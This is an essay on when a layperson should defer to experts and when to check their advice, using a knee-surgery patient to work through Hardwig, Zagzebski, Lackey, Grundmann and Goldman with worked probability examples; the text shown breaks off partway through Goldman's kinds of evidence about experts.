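# Deferring to expert advice while still checking it: patients, doctors and users of AI assistants

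## What does it mean to defer to an expert and still check?

To defer to an expert is to believe or do what the expert says because the expert says it. Patients defer to doctors, house buyers to surveyors and doctors to laboratories, and many people now take advice from AI assistants in much the same way. Experts make mistakes, and some gain from the advice they give, so the people who follow them have a reason to check. Philosophers of knowledge and trust have argued for decades about whether a person can sensibly defer to an expert and still check the advice.

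Suppose Joan, who is 58, has had pain in her left knee for five months. A scan shows torn cartilage, and a surgeon advises keyhole surgery to trim it. The operation is elective, so she can delay or refuse it without risking an emergency. Joan has no medical training. The surgeon has done hundreds of these operations, and his hospital earns a fee for each one. He is probably right, but Joan would like to know how sure she can be of that before she has the operation.

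Joan defers to her surgeon if she believes surgery would help because he believes it. If she studied the scan and the research and reached that conclusion herself, she would be agreeing with him without deferring. She can also sensibly defer only on matters within his expertise. Worsnip points out in *Deference to Experts*, a survey of the debate, that an economist who knows which policies maximise GDP has no special expertise on whether GDP is the thing to maximise. Similarly, the surgeon knows what trimming a cartilage tends to do, but it is for Joan to decide whether the likely relief is worth several weeks away from work.

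A person can believe advice without acting on it, or the reverse. Owens, in *What Is the Problem with Authority?*, describes a patient whose doctor convinces him that he ought to go to hospital but who stays away out of fear. Joan may instead have the operation while doubting that she needs it, perhaps because she trusts the surgeon's guess more than her own. Her choice is coherent because acting as if a claim is true does not imply believing it, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* notes. People often plan around a premise they are undecided about.

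A stricter account links deferring in action to deferring in belief. *Deference Done Better*, a paper in formal epistemology, defines deferring to someone as preferring to use that person's opinions instead of your own, whatever the decision. Suppose Joan lets the surgeon's opinion settle the decision about her own operation, but would go by her own doubts if her sister, who has a similar knee problem, asked her what to do. On the stricter account, she has followed his advice without deferring to his opinion. In the ordinary sense, she has deferred in action but not in belief.

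Neither kind of deference is obedience. For Owens, a command is an attempt to put someone under an obligation simply by declaring it, and a soldier who obeys one can refer any critic to his officer. A doctor has no such power. Joan might owe it to her family to look after her knee, but the surgeon cannot create that obligation by declaring it. She still decides whether to go ahead, and she can change her mind the week before.

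### Why everyone depends on experts

The best-known argument that Joan should defer at all is in the philosopher John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). Hardwig began by listing things he believed without having the evidence for them, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his irregular heartbeat was of a particular type. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them, because there is too much evidence and much of it is accessible only to people with long training.

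Hardwig answered that a person can have good reasons to believe something by having good reasons to think that someone else has good reasons to believe it. Joan's reasons are the surgeon's training and his years of work on knees, while the surgeon's own reasons are about the knee. Hardwig thought this was enough even if the layperson has not done the inquiry, could not do it, cannot judge the evidence and may not understand it. Anyone who denies this has to say that a very large share of the beliefs in any complex society are irrational, and that people become less rational as their society learns more.

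Experts also have to defer to other experts. Hardwig's example was a 99-author physics paper on short-lived particles. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps 50 more. Many of the authors would not have known how a given number in the paper was produced. A surgeon reading a radiologist's report is likewise in the position of a layperson.

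Philosophers call someone in the surgeon's position an epistemic authority, meaning a person you recognise as better placed than you to reach the truth on a subject. Hardwig argued that where expert opinion exists, the rational layperson ought not to make up her own mind, and that a patient who has heard conflicting medical opinions should not read up a little and then make her own diagnosis. Philosophers have also long disputed whether an authority's word should replace Joan's own reasons or only count alongside them.

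Hardwig held that Joan's reasons for trusting the surgeon are not evidence that the operation will help. Worsnip replies that this idea of evidence is needlessly narrow, since a reliable person's statement is itself evidence for what they say. This correction makes checking easier to justify in practice, because evidence can be stronger or weaker. Joan can ask how strong the surgeon's word is as evidence on this question and what would weaken it.

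Even on Hardwig's strict view, Joan may do a good deal of checking. Hardwig wrote that he might spot the more obvious quacks by asking the right questions. He could also ask other doctors about a specialist, though he would then be depending on those doctors instead. He accepted that a layperson may rationally refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the outcome, is lying or is covering for colleagues. A layperson may also raise objections, provided that she lets people with the expertise decide whether they hold. But he ruled out Joan overruling the surgeon on the basis of her own reading.

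### Trust, reliance and the right to stop

Whether checking insults the surgeon, or shows that Joan does not trust him, depends on what trust is. People rely on alarm clocks and shelves, in that they plan on them working. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, most philosophers treat trust as reliance plus some extra factor, but they disagree about what it is. Annette Baier, who began much of the modern debate, says it is the other person's goodwill, while Katherine Hawley says it is a commitment the other person has made. The difference between trust and reliance is clearest when things go wrong, because a broken alarm clock only disappoints its owner, while a person who breaks trust betrays someone. Joan would be disappointed if the surgeon made an honest mistake about the tear, but she would have good reason to feel betrayed if he recommended surgery to fill his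 operating list.

Too much checking is incompatible with this kind of trust. A person who lends out a car and then secretly follows it to make sure the driver goes where he promised no longer seems to trust him. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that buying extra insurance before lending the car is different, because insurance limits the damage from a crash and does not monitor the driver. Nobody has managed to say exactly where harmless checking becomes too much monitoring. Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* describes a form of trust in which any checking is awkward, because trusting a climbing rope, for example, means no longer asking whether it will hold. Joan cannot hold that attitude towards the surgeon's diagnosis while she is testing it.

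People usually trust someone to do a particular thing. Joan can trust the surgeon to operate well and to tell her honestly what he thinks, while still checking whether he is right that the tear is causing her pain. On that one point she needs only what the philosopher Paul Faulkner calls predictive trust, which means relying on someone and believing that they will prove reliable. She can revise that belief in light of new evidence without anyone being betrayed.

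Someone who checks an expert's advice does not necessarily disbelieve it. Friedman (2019) observes in *Checking Again* that doctors may know they have to amputate a patient's right arm, and the patient still hopes they look at the chart first. Woodard, in *Why Double-Check?*, argues that a person can rationally double-check something while knowing it, because the check can add certainty, make the belief more resilient, or make the person more sensitive to error. Weatherson (2024), in *Inquiry*, credits Jessica Brown with the earlier and stronger claim that in plenty of cases someone knows a thing and ought to check it anyway.

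So Joan can adopt what one might call self-imposed deference. She decides by her own judgement to follow the surgeon, but she keeps forming her own view and keeps the right to stop deferring. The phrase describes a practice and is not the name of an established theory, though Hardwig came close to the idea when he wrote that he could choose where to establish his intellectual autonomy. Joan needs her own view to notice when something the surgeon says does not fit, but she does not act on it in place of his.

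### What Joan can check, and when

A source check tests the adviser, which here means looking at the surgeon's credentials, record and conflicts of interest. Joan can do this before she agrees to anything, and she needs little medical knowledge to find out whether he holds a licence or whether the hospital earns a fee. His reliability is harder to check. Worsnip explains that to learn whether an expert has usually been right, a person needs an independent way of knowing the right answers, and someone who had that would hardly need the expert.

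In a content check, she tests the advice itself by looking at its reasoning, its evidence or its agreement with other sources. She can do this before the operation too, as far as her competence allows. She can notice that the letter names the wrong knee, or ask why the surgeon blames the tear rather than something else and what he expects to happen if she waits three months. Rereading the scan herself would not help. Worsnip argues that below some threshold of competence, adding your own judgement is likely only to make matters worse, and that it is not irrational to decline to weigh evidence you are not competent to weigh.

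An outcome check tests whether following the advice had the predicted result, so Joan can do it only after she has followed the advice. The prediction must also be definite enough to turn out wrong, such as that she will walk downstairs without pain by the spring. When advice is easy to reverse, this can be the best check available, because she can try an exercise for a month and then drop it. It is less useful to her for surgery, because she learns the result only after the operation, and if her knee feels better she cannot tell whether it would have recovered without one. Her result is more useful to other people, because it joins those of the surgeon's other patients in his record, which the next patient can use as a source check.

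Any of these checks is worth more if it is independent, so that errors in the advice do not cause errors in the check. If the radiologist misread the scan and a second surgeon works from the same report, both surgeons may be wrong for the same reason, and their agreement should reassure Joan very little. Worsnip cites an extreme case from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, in which a source that repeats whatever another says without judging it adds no weight. Experts rarely depend on each other this completely, since they do look over each other's work, and partial independence still adds some weight.

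### Calibrated trust

Checks are supposed to help Joan follow good advice and reject bad advice. A single decision can turn out in four ways.

| | Joan follows the advice | Joan rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| The surgeon is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| The surgeon is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Overreliance is following wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting right advice. One decision is little evidence of how well a person judges whom to trust, because luck affects whether the advice is right. A patient who follows a known quack may happen to get sound advice, and one who picks a careful surgeon may still get bad advice.

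Trust is calibrated when, over many decisions, it rises and falls with the adviser's reliability. This does not guarantee appropriate reliance. Suppose a surgeon is right in 90 cases out of 100 and his patients trust him to exactly that degree. If they cannot tell which ten cases he has wrong, they will probably all follow his advice, and ten of them will follow wrong advice even though their trust is calibrated. To do better, they need a check that identifies those ten cases.

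### When a check pays

Such a check has costs of its own. It takes time or money, and it can raise a false alarm, so that Joan refuses an operation that would have helped her. A check is worth making when

Checking an expert's advice is worth doing when the expected loss it prevents, minus the expected harm from false alarms, outweighs the time, effort and money it takes. The expected loss prevented is the chance that the advice is wrong, times the chance that the check finds the error, times the loss avoided by finding it. The expected harm from false alarms is the chance that the advice is right, times the chance that the check wrongly flags it, times the harm a false alarm does.

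Suppose, using invented figures, that the surgeon's advice is wrong 10% of the time, that a check would find half of those errors, and that finding one would save Joan a loss she values at £10,000. The expected benefit of checking is 0.10 × 0.50 × £10,000 = £500. Suppose also that the check raises a false alarm for 5% of sound advice, and that each false alarm does £2,000 of harm. The expected harm is 0.90 × 0.05 × £2,000 = £90. The check is therefore worth up to £410 to Joan, and if it takes an afternoon and a £150 fee, she should probably make it.

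Among 1,000 patients like Joan, that check would catch 50 of the 100 errors and raise 45 false alarms. Nearly half of the alarms would be false, which is a good reason to discuss an alarm with the surgeon, or with another surgeon, before cancelling anything.

The result depends heavily on the quality of the check. If Joan tried to read the scan herself and did no better than a coin toss, she would still find half the errors, but she would also reject half of the sound advice, and the sum would fall from 410 to minus 400. This illustrates Hardwig's warning about home diagnosis. A check is also less useful when it isn't independent of the original advice. If the second surgeon works from the same misread report and so finds only 10% of the errors, with false alarms unchanged, the sum falls to 10. And if the first surgeon were wrong only 1% of the time, the original check would do more harm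 than good, and Joan should turn it down even if it were free.

The same arithmetic bears on Friedman's puzzle about what is wrong with repeatedly checking that the stove is off, given that each look brings more information. Each clean result lowers the chance that there is an error left to find. In Joan's case, one clean check lowers it from 10% to about 5.5%. A second check, equally good and fully independent, is then worth about 180, and a third about 50. A fourth has a negative value even if she pays nothing for it.

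## Should an expert's word replace your own reasons or be weighed with them?

Before Joan saw the surgeon, she had reasons to doubt that she needed an operation. The pain had eased a little over the past month, and a neighbour with a similar knee had recovered by doing exercises. The surgeon has now told her that surgery would help. On the preemption view, his word replaces her own reasons, so she believes surgery would help only because he believes it. On the total-evidence view, his word is one more piece of evidence, possibly a very strong one, which she weighs with everything else she knows.

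Joan will usually follow the surgeon on either view. The two views have different implications when she already agrees with him, when she knows something he doesn't, and when his advice sounds absurd.

### Zagzebski's thesis and its political origin

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski gave the preemption view its best-known form in her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*. She argues that an authority's belief gives a person a reason to believe the same thing, and that this reason "replaces my other reasons relevant to believing p", where p is the claim. Baril's review of the book sets out a second condition, content-independence, under which Joan would have had just as good a reason to believe that surgery was useless if the surgeon had believed that instead.

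Joan doesn't have to forget her own reasons. In *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, Lackey explains this with Zagzebski's example of a driver at a red light. A driver who accepts the law's authority stops because the law requires it. She knows she is late and that a fine would be expensive, but she doesn't weigh these facts before braking. Joan can likewise remember her neighbour's knee without letting it count for or against the operation.

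Zagzebski adapted her thesis from Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher who used the idea of preemption to explain political authority. The philosopher Katherine Dormandy has pointed out that the analogy between law and belief is imperfect. Raz thought that a directive displaces only a person's reasons against complying, so someone may refrain from killing both because it is illegal and because it is wrong. In Zagzebski's account, an authority displaces a person's reasons both for and against a belief. Dormandy also notes that people may have to comply with a judge's mistaken ruling until a higher court overturns it, because courts could not keep order otherwise. Patients have no similar obligation to believe a mistaken diagnosis until another doctor corrects it.

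For Zagzebski, the surgeon is an authority for Joan if Joan conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing him than by working the question out herself. Zagzebski argues from the trust that everyone has to place in their own faculties. Other people's faculties are much like Joan's, so consistency requires her to trust them too, and some of those people are better placed than she is. Baril doubts the step from trusting oneself to trusting others, because Zagzebski's reason for self-trust is that doubting oneself causes inner conflict, which is no reason to trust anybody else. Similarly, if someone offered you a cupcake for trusting yourself, that would give you no reason to trust Joe, however similar his faculties were to yours.

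### The track-record argument

Raz had a simpler argument, which Zagzebski also uses. Suppose an authority is wrong less often than you are on some range of questions, and you give its opinion extra weight but still make up your own mind each time. Your error rate falls to the authority's rate where you side with it, but stays as high as before where you overrule it. So you can match the authority only by letting it decide every time.

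Suppose 1,000 patients each face a yes-or-no question, such as whether surgery would help. The surgeon is right 90% of the time and the patients are right 60% of the time. The surgeon's and patients' errors are independent, so a patient is no more likely to be wrong when the surgeon is wrong.

| | Surgeon right | Surgeon wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Patient right | 540 | 60 |
| Patient wrong | 360 | 40 |

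If every patient defers to the surgeon, 900 get the right answer. If each patient tosses a coin to decide whether to follow the surgeon or her own judgment, only 750 do. That difference of 150 patients is the loss Raz had in mind.

But a patient who weighs the evidence properly will side with the surgeon whenever they disagree, rather than toss a coin. They disagree in 420 of the 1,000 cases, and he is right in 360 of those, or 86%. By following him in all 420, she also gets 900 cases right. The argument is therefore an objection to giving one's own opinion too much weight, not to the total-evidence view. Lackey argues more generally that a person would be right just as often if an expert's word always outweighed her other reasons without replacing them.

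Zagzebski also appeals to experiments in which people did worse than rats. If a light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise, people tend to guess green about 75% of the time and are right in about 62.5% of cases. Rats choose green every time and are right in 75%. Lackey replies that people could keep all their reasons and still match the rats if they always followed the strongest one.

The two views do differ on how confident a patient should be. When she and the surgeon agree, he is right in 540 cases out of 580, or 93%. A patient who weighs the evidence is therefore 93% confident when they agree and 86% confident when they disagree, whereas one who preempts is 90% confident throughout. Weighing is slightly more accurate as measured by the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's confidence and the truth. Weighing scores 0.089 and preempting scores 0.090, where lower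 is better.

Arnon Keren, who has himself defended preemption, thinks the track-record argument fails for another reason. A layperson could make fewer errors than the expert by suspending judgement in some of the cases where they disagree. In the table, patients who formed no belief whenever they disagreed with the surgeon would hold 40 false beliefs instead of 100, but they would also give up 360 true ones. The philosopher Sofia Bokros, who assesses the debate purely in terms of accuracy, answers that suspending judgement improves accuracy only if the expert does worse than someone with no idea at all, and nobody should treat such an expert as an authority. Bokros is right about what to believe, but Joan also has a decision to make. She can postpone it, so a disagreement may be a good reason for her to find out more.

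### What the patient knows and the surgeon does not

The surgeon's advantage can disappear if Joan has evidence that he lacks. Suppose he says a certain antibiotic is safe for her, and he is right about such things 90% of the time. Joan knows she is allergic to it, and patients are right about such allergies 95% of the time. If the errors are again independent, then in 1,000 such cases only the surgeon is right 45 times and only the patient is right 95 times. The surgeon is therefore right in only 32% of their disagreements, and Joan should not take the antibiotic on his word.

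Defenders of preemption can accept this. Grundmann holds in *Preemptive Authority* that an expert's judgement displaces a layperson's reasons only under three conditions. She must have no reason to think that she has relevant evidence the expert hasn't considered, that his judgement rests on matters outside his field, or that the same evidence reasonably supports more than one answer. If the surgeon has never heard about the allergy, the first condition fails.

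It would be best for Joan to tell him. The philosopher Adam Elga suggests treating some advisers as gurus, which means believing what they would believe if they also had your extra evidence. Bokros agrees that this would be more accurate than deferring to the adviser's present opinion, but she doubts that laypeople can often do it. She imagines an amateur detective who finds a clue that the police have missed. He takes it as evidence that suspect B is the murderer, but the chief inspector, who has the whole file, might see that it fits her case against suspect A. He should give her the clue and then defer to her conclusion.

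An allergy is unusual because Joan knows what it implies. If she has noticed that her knee hurts more on the stairs, she probably can't tell whether this counts for or against surgery. If the surgeon has already taken that pain into account, she also shouldn't lower her confidence because of it, since that would count the same evidence twice.

Joan is the better judge of some questions, such as whether she is in pain, even though she has no training. The surgeon may know more than she does about what causes the pain. But Grundmann says that a patient in terrible pain can reject a doctor's claim, based on a brain scan, that she has none, because her way of finding out is better than the doctor's.

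### When the patient already agrees

Suppose instead that Joan's knee catches when she twists it, and she has already concluded from this that the tear is causing her trouble. The surgeon then tells her the same thing. On Zagzebski's thesis, his belief should replace the catching as her reason for believing it.

In *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), Jäger argues that preemption, or replacing your own reasons with an authority's word, gives problematic results when you and the authority share a belief. He calls Zagzebski's approach Hobbesian and proposes a Socratic one, in which the authority also helps people see how their own considerations fit among the reasons for and against a claim. The surgeon might tell Joan that the catching does point to the tear, while the ache she gets at night could have several causes. She would hold the same belief but understand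 it better.

Dormandy objects that a belief resting on two good reasons is often better supported than a belief resting on one, and is also more stable. She imagines a botanist on an Alpine hike telling a hiker who has done some reading on the subject that some purple flowers are Bavarian gentians. If the botanist turns out to be a fraud, the reading is still good evidence. But a hiker who had come to rely on the botanist alone would have to go back to that reading, and might have forgotten it by then.

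Keren worries that this counts the same evidence twice, since the botanist has probably considered the same features of the flower. Dormandy answers that the reading is still a separate piece of information for the hiker, because it would still stand if the botanist turned out to be a fraud. The table supports Dormandy if the errors are independent, because agreement then raises the patient's confidence from 90% to 93%. But if Joan had got her opinion from a remark the surgeon made a month ago, their agreement would add nothing.

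Dormandy also holds that a layperson's reasons against an authority's belief lose all their force, because the authority has presumably considered and rejected them. This is harder to accept alongside her first claim. The surgeon is right in 90% of all 1,000 cases, so if he is right more often than that when the patient agrees with him, he must be right less often when she disagrees. Patients who raised their confidence to 93% after every agreement and kept it at 90% after every disagreement would average about 92%, which is slightly too confident.

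Grundmann defends preemption even when Joan and the surgeon agree. He argues that she may have reached the right answer by luck or bad reasoning, so relying on the surgeon is safer. Understanding, for Grundmann, is a further goal to pursue after accepting what the expert says. Joan can practise reasoning to the expert's conclusions, and once she regularly reaches them unaided, she is an expert herself and may rely on her own understanding. This account fits medical training, but it is less help to Joan, who wants to understand one operation well enough to decide about it.

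Some preemptionists argue instead from the nature of trust. If trusting an authority means lowering your guard, they say, you have to stop using your own reasons even as a back-up. Jäger argues in *The Trust Argument for Preemptionism* that this doesn't support their view. Keeping a reason in reserve seems compatible with trust, just as you can trust someone with your car and still take out extra insurance.

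### Outrageous advice

Zagzebski herself raised the best-known problem for preemption. Suppose your doctor tells you to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of your life. If the doctor's word replaces your own reasons, you seem to have none left for refusing. Zagzebski answers that you can stop treating the doctor as an authority, because you trust your judgement that the doctor is a good guide less than your belief that you shouldn't take so many pills.

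Lackey finds this answer inadequate for two reasons. First, the advice sounds absurd only when compared with other things the patient knows, and preemption forbids that comparison. Second, some people never withdraw their trust. Lackey imagines a churchgoer who regards her pastor as an authority on moral matters, and he tells her that women are morally inferior to men. If the churchgoer still regards him as an authority after hearing this, Zagzebski has to say that it is rational for her to believe it.

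Grundmann agrees that Zagzebski's answer fails, but he thinks preemption can survive without it. In their paper *Epistemic Authority*, Constantin and Grundmann defend a limited version of the view based on undercutting defeat, which happens when you learn something that makes a piece of evidence unusable. Suppose some widgets look red to you, and then a reliable colleague tells you they are under a red lamp. Their looking red no longer supports the belief that they are red. In the same way, Joan learns from the surgeon's opinion that someone more skilled has already evaluated her evidence, so she should no longer rely on it directly.

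The comparison shows why Zagzebski's answer fails. However red the widgets look, their colour can't show that your colleague was wrong about the lamp. Likewise, if the surgeon's opinion has undercut Joan's medical reasons, she can't use those reasons to discredit him. They can still make the surgeon's advice feel absurd to her, and Grundmann says this is how she could notice something odd.

Grundmann does let a layperson use evidence from outside the expert's field. A patient told to take 4,000 pills an hour has never heard of anyone getting such a prescription, which suggests that most doctors would disagree with hers. A reader with no physics can reject a physicist's argument if it contains an obvious contradiction. Grundmann goes through eight outrageous claims and finds grounds of this kind for rejecting six. He finds none for the pills or the pastor's teaching when the listener lives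 in a community with no access to other experts, and he accepts that such a listener would be rational to believe them. He adds that a patient whose life is at stake might reasonably need more than one doctor's word before acting.

He has a good reason for not letting people reject whatever sounds absurd, since experts often say true things that sound absurd. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door with no car behind it and offers a switch. Switching raises the chance of winning from one third to two thirds, but about 85% of people in studies stick with their first choice.

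Bokros offers a less demanding solution. She says it is irrational to regard someone as an authority on a claim and yet refuse to defer to them on it. Joan can avoid this either by deferring or by deciding that the person is not an authority on this claim after all. To choose between them, Bokros tentatively suggests comparing how likely the claim seemed beforehand with how likely it was that you had misjudged the adviser. Suppose your doctor tells you to take 4,000 pills an hour. Beforehand, you were 99% sure that the doctor knew better than you, and 99.9999% sure that you shouldn't take that many pills. That left a 1% chance that you had misjudged the doctor and only a one-in-a-million chance that the advice was right, so you should stop treating the doctor as an authority on it. If Joan thought beforehand that surgery had a 30% chance of helping, the same comparison favours deferring.

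This is closer to how a sensible patient would react than Grundmann's account is, since nobody needs to think about what other doctors prescribe before refusing the pills. It lets Joan's own medical beliefs affect whom she treats as an authority, which Grundmann rules out. It also depends on her starting probabilities being reasonable. The churchgoer who grew up hearing the pastor's views may not find them improbable, and the rule would then give her no reason to doubt him.

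### The expert as adviser

Lackey concludes that people should always treat experts as advisers, whose testimony is evidence to weigh with the rest, and never as authorities. Her model is the expert witness. Jurors often hear experts for both the prosecution and the defence, and nobody tells them to let one expert's word replace everything else they have heard. Doing so would leave little point in having jurors.

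Advisers also owe people explanations. Lackey describes an oncologist, Matilda, who was away when a patient's test results arrived. A competent colleague tells her only that the diagnosis is pancreatic cancer, and she states this to the patient as fact. The diagnosis is correct, and Matilda may well know that it is. But she could not answer any questions about it, and Lackey thinks an expert who states a diagnosis should be able to explain it. Preemptionists have trouble explaining what is wrong here, because on their view the patient already has all the reason he needs to believe the diagnosis.

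Someone who has relied on one person's word for years also risks losing that authority. She has had no need to notice contrary evidence or hear other opinions, so if she finds out that he was a fraud, she has very little to go on. Lackey compares this to an epistemic catastrophe, and Dormandy saw the same danger in relying only on the botanist.

Lackey suggests that a person could be right more often than an authority by following it except when she is certain it is wrong. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 patients are certain that the surgeon is wrong, and overrule him. The patients improve on his 900 correct answers only if more than ten of those 20 are right. Bokros objects that if patients could reliably pick out the surgeon's mistakes, he would not be their authority on those questions. This objection concerns the meaning of "authority" and doesn't show whether Joan's certainty is a good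 sign that he is wrong. Grundmann cites studies by Kruger and Dunning which suggest that incompetent people tend not to notice their incompetence. Joan's certainty is therefore weak evidence about how cartilage heals, though it is strong evidence about which knee hurts.

In real cases Joan will also be unsure how good the surgeon is. Bokros proposes that she should then take a weighted average:

new confidence = (surgeon's confidence × chance that he is better placed) + (her own confidence × chance that he is not)

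Suppose the surgeon is 90% confident that surgery will help, and Joan was 40% confident before she met him. If she is 95% sure that he is better placed to judge, her new confidence is 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 87.5%. If she is only 70% sure, it is 75%. She would adopt his 90% only if she were completely certain that he is better placed. Since almost nobody should be that certain about anyone, Bokros concludes that the total-evidence view is right in the great majority of cases, although a layperson's own opinion will usually make very little difference.

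Bokros acknowledges that the formula assumes the layperson has no evidence the expert lacks. When patients whose errors were independent of the surgeon's agreed with the surgeon, the right confidence was 93%, but an average of 90% and 60% can't exceed 90%. So the formula suits a patient whose reasons the surgeon has already taken into account, but it understates the value of an opinion reached separately.

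Grundmann believes that the juror's way of thinking does harm outside the courtroom. In *Facing Epistemic Authorities* (2021), he criticises the principles that people should think critically for themselves without restriction and that every rational person's judgement deserves some weight. He argues that both conflict with what rationality requires, and that they help to spread conspiracy theories and undermine trust in experts. The first claim is philosophical, and the table shows how much patients can lose by overruling a better judge. The second can't be established by an argument about rational belief alone, because it is about what causes distrust. In *Expert Authority and the Limits of Critical Thinking* (2026), Grundmann aims to take experts' authority seriously while keeping it open to rational scrutiny by laypeople.

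### Self-imposed deference as a middle course

Joan can make her decision without settling this dispute. She can practise self-imposed deference by writing down her own view, and what would make her stop, before she acts on the surgeon's advice. She might write: "I think exercise would probably do as well. I'll have the operation unless the pain has gone by the first of June, another surgeon who examines me advises against it, or the paperwork names the wrong knee." If any of these happens, she postpones the operation and asks about it.

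The track-record argument mostly does not apply to this policy, because Joan's own view does not decide what she does. If nothing on her list happens, she is right as often as the surgeon is. Her view still helps her decide when to check. In the table, 60 of the surgeon's 100 errors fall in the 420 cases where the patient disagrees with him. He is wrong in 14% of those cases and in 7% of the cases where the patient agrees.

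Joan's own opinion can make a substantial difference to whether checking is worthwhile. The check described earlier was worth £410 to her before its cost. It is worth about £629 if she disagrees with the surgeon and about £252 if she agrees. Suppose the check costs £400 in fees and time. If all 1,000 patients got it, they would gain an average of £10 each. If only those who disagreed got it, the average gain over all 1,000 would be £96. An opinion that is right only 60% of the time is therefore good enough for deciding when to get a second opinion, though it would be a poor basis for overruling a surgeon. A preemptionist could accept this, since Joan is using her opinion to decide whether to look for more evidence, not whether surgery works.

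Joan should also set her conditions early. Lackey quotes the philosopher Paulina Sliwa's warning that people who worry about their own bias may bring the same bias to any further deliberation, and so talk themselves out of good advice. Joan is likely to be frightened the night before the operation, so that is a bad time to reconsider the evidence on cartilage. Her conditions should concern things she can judge well, such as whether she is still in pain. If one of them were "unless I read something that convinces me otherwise", she would be back to relying on her own medical judgement.

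Keeping a record also gives some protection against losing an authority. If Joan learns next year that the surgeon exaggerated his results, she will still have her original reasons and the date she wrote them down. The record does less to meet the objections about agreement, because writing a reason down does not help her understand it, and her belief gains no support from a reason she refuses to count. To get what Jäger and Dormandy want, she would also have to ask the surgeon how her reasons bear on the case and let the good ones count.

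Outrageous advice is harder to handle, because nobody would think to put 4,000 pills an hour on a list. Joan also needs a general condition, such as pausing to ask whenever the advice seems absurd or dangerous. Applying it takes some of the medical judgement that Grundmann wants to exclude. This does little harm if she only asks, since a question should not lead her to reject advice that is surprising but sound. But she has time to ask only because her operation is elective. A patient with a burst appendix may be seriously harmed while waiting for a second surgeon.

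The policy also doesn't settle how confident Joan should be. If she disagrees with the surgeon, she should be 90% confident that he is right on the preemption view and 86% confident on the total-evidence view. She would probably have the operation either way. But if she had decided to accept its risks only for at least an 88% chance of benefit, she would have it on the preemption view and decline it on the total-evidence view. The total-evidence view is the better guide in that case if she formed her opinion independently of his.

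Finally, Joan could choose her conditions badly. She will keep postponing treatment she needs if they are too sensitive, and she will never stop if they are too lax. The churchgoer could adopt the same policy, but if everyone she respects belongs to the pastor's church, a condition such as "unless someone I respect disagrees with him" will never be met.

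## How can a non-expert tell which expert to trust?

Suppose Joan also sees a rheumatologist, a doctor who treats joints without operating on them. The rheumatologist thinks the tear is probably harmless and three months of exercises would help as much as surgery. The surgeon still recommends the operation. Joan was ready to defer to an expert, but she now has two who disagree.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* distinguishes two ways of choosing between experts. If two doctors disagree about Joan's knee, she could try to settle the question herself or work out which doctor is more reliable. She is unlikely to settle the question because she lacks the doctors' training, and judging their reliability seems to require the same training. Plato raised this difficulty in the *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether anyone can tell a real doctor from an impostor.

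Hardwig described a layperson's trust in an expert as at least partly blind. Goldman is more hopeful in *Experts* (2001). He compares the layperson to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The juror did not see the crime but can still find out whether each witness was there and has good eyesight. Goldman considers five kinds of similar evidence about experts: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and other appraisals, interests and biases, and track records.

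### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Joan can listen to the doctors' arguments. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if only experts can tell whether it is true, and exoteric if a layperson can tell too. Most of what the surgeon says about cartilage is esoteric for Joan, so she can't judge his argument directly, but she can watch how the two doctors answer each other. Suppose the rheumatologist says that many people of Joan's age have tears like hers and no pain, and Joan takes this to the surgeon. If he has no reply, while the rheumatologist has a reply to everything he says, Goldman would count that as some evidence that the rheumatologist knows more about the question.

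A doctor's ability to answer objections is weak evidence of expertise, because Joan can see that the doctor replied but often can't tell whether the reply was any good. Goldman warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. Alexander Guerrero adds in *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts* that a good coach would train an expert to answer every objection confidently, even when the expert had no real answer.

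Joan can also ask what other experts think. Goldman uses probability theory to show how much their agreement is worth, depending on how independent they are. In odds form, his point is:

odds that surgery would help, after hearing both = odds beforehand × A × B

A is how many times more likely the surgeon is to recommend surgery if it would help than if it would not. B is how many times more likely a colleague is to back that recommendation if it is right than if it is wrong.

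Suppose Joan starts at even odds that surgery would help, and the surgeon is right 90% of the time whether or not it would. A is then 0.90 ÷ 0.10 = 9, so his recommendation raises her odds to 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. The effect of a colleague's agreement depends on how the colleague decides.

| The colleague | B | Joan's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Judges independently and is right 90% of the time | 9 | 99% |
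| Backs 95% of the surgeon's right recommendations and 60% of his wrong ones | 1.6 | 93% |
| Backs 80% of his recommendations, right or wrong | 1 | 90% |

A colleague who disagrees with the surgeon a fifth of the time may still add no evidence when he agrees. His agreement can be useful, even after he has heard the surgeon's reasons, if he looks for problems with them and would object if he found any. When experts are divided, a small group who work independently can therefore provide better evidence than a larger group who follow a few leaders. Goldman says he would not tell a novice to believe creationists over evolutionary scientists even if there were more creationists.

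Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, since a degree shows that established experts think someone has mastered the methods and basic facts of the field. Credentials help Joan to rule out impostors. But the surgeon and the rheumatologist both have good credentials, so she can't use them to decide who is right. Credentials can also mislead her if someone qualified in one field gives advice in a neighbouring one, or if the profession's methods are poor. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued in 1994 that mental health professionals had impressive credentials but doubtful expertise.

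An expert's interests are often easier to discover. Goldman reports a 1999 study in which Friedberg and colleagues examined published research on new cancer drugs. They found that 38% of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Distortion may not explain the whole gap, because companies might choose to sponsor studies of their more promising drugs. Even so, a reader who knows that a drug company paid for a study has good reason to examine a favourable result more carefully.

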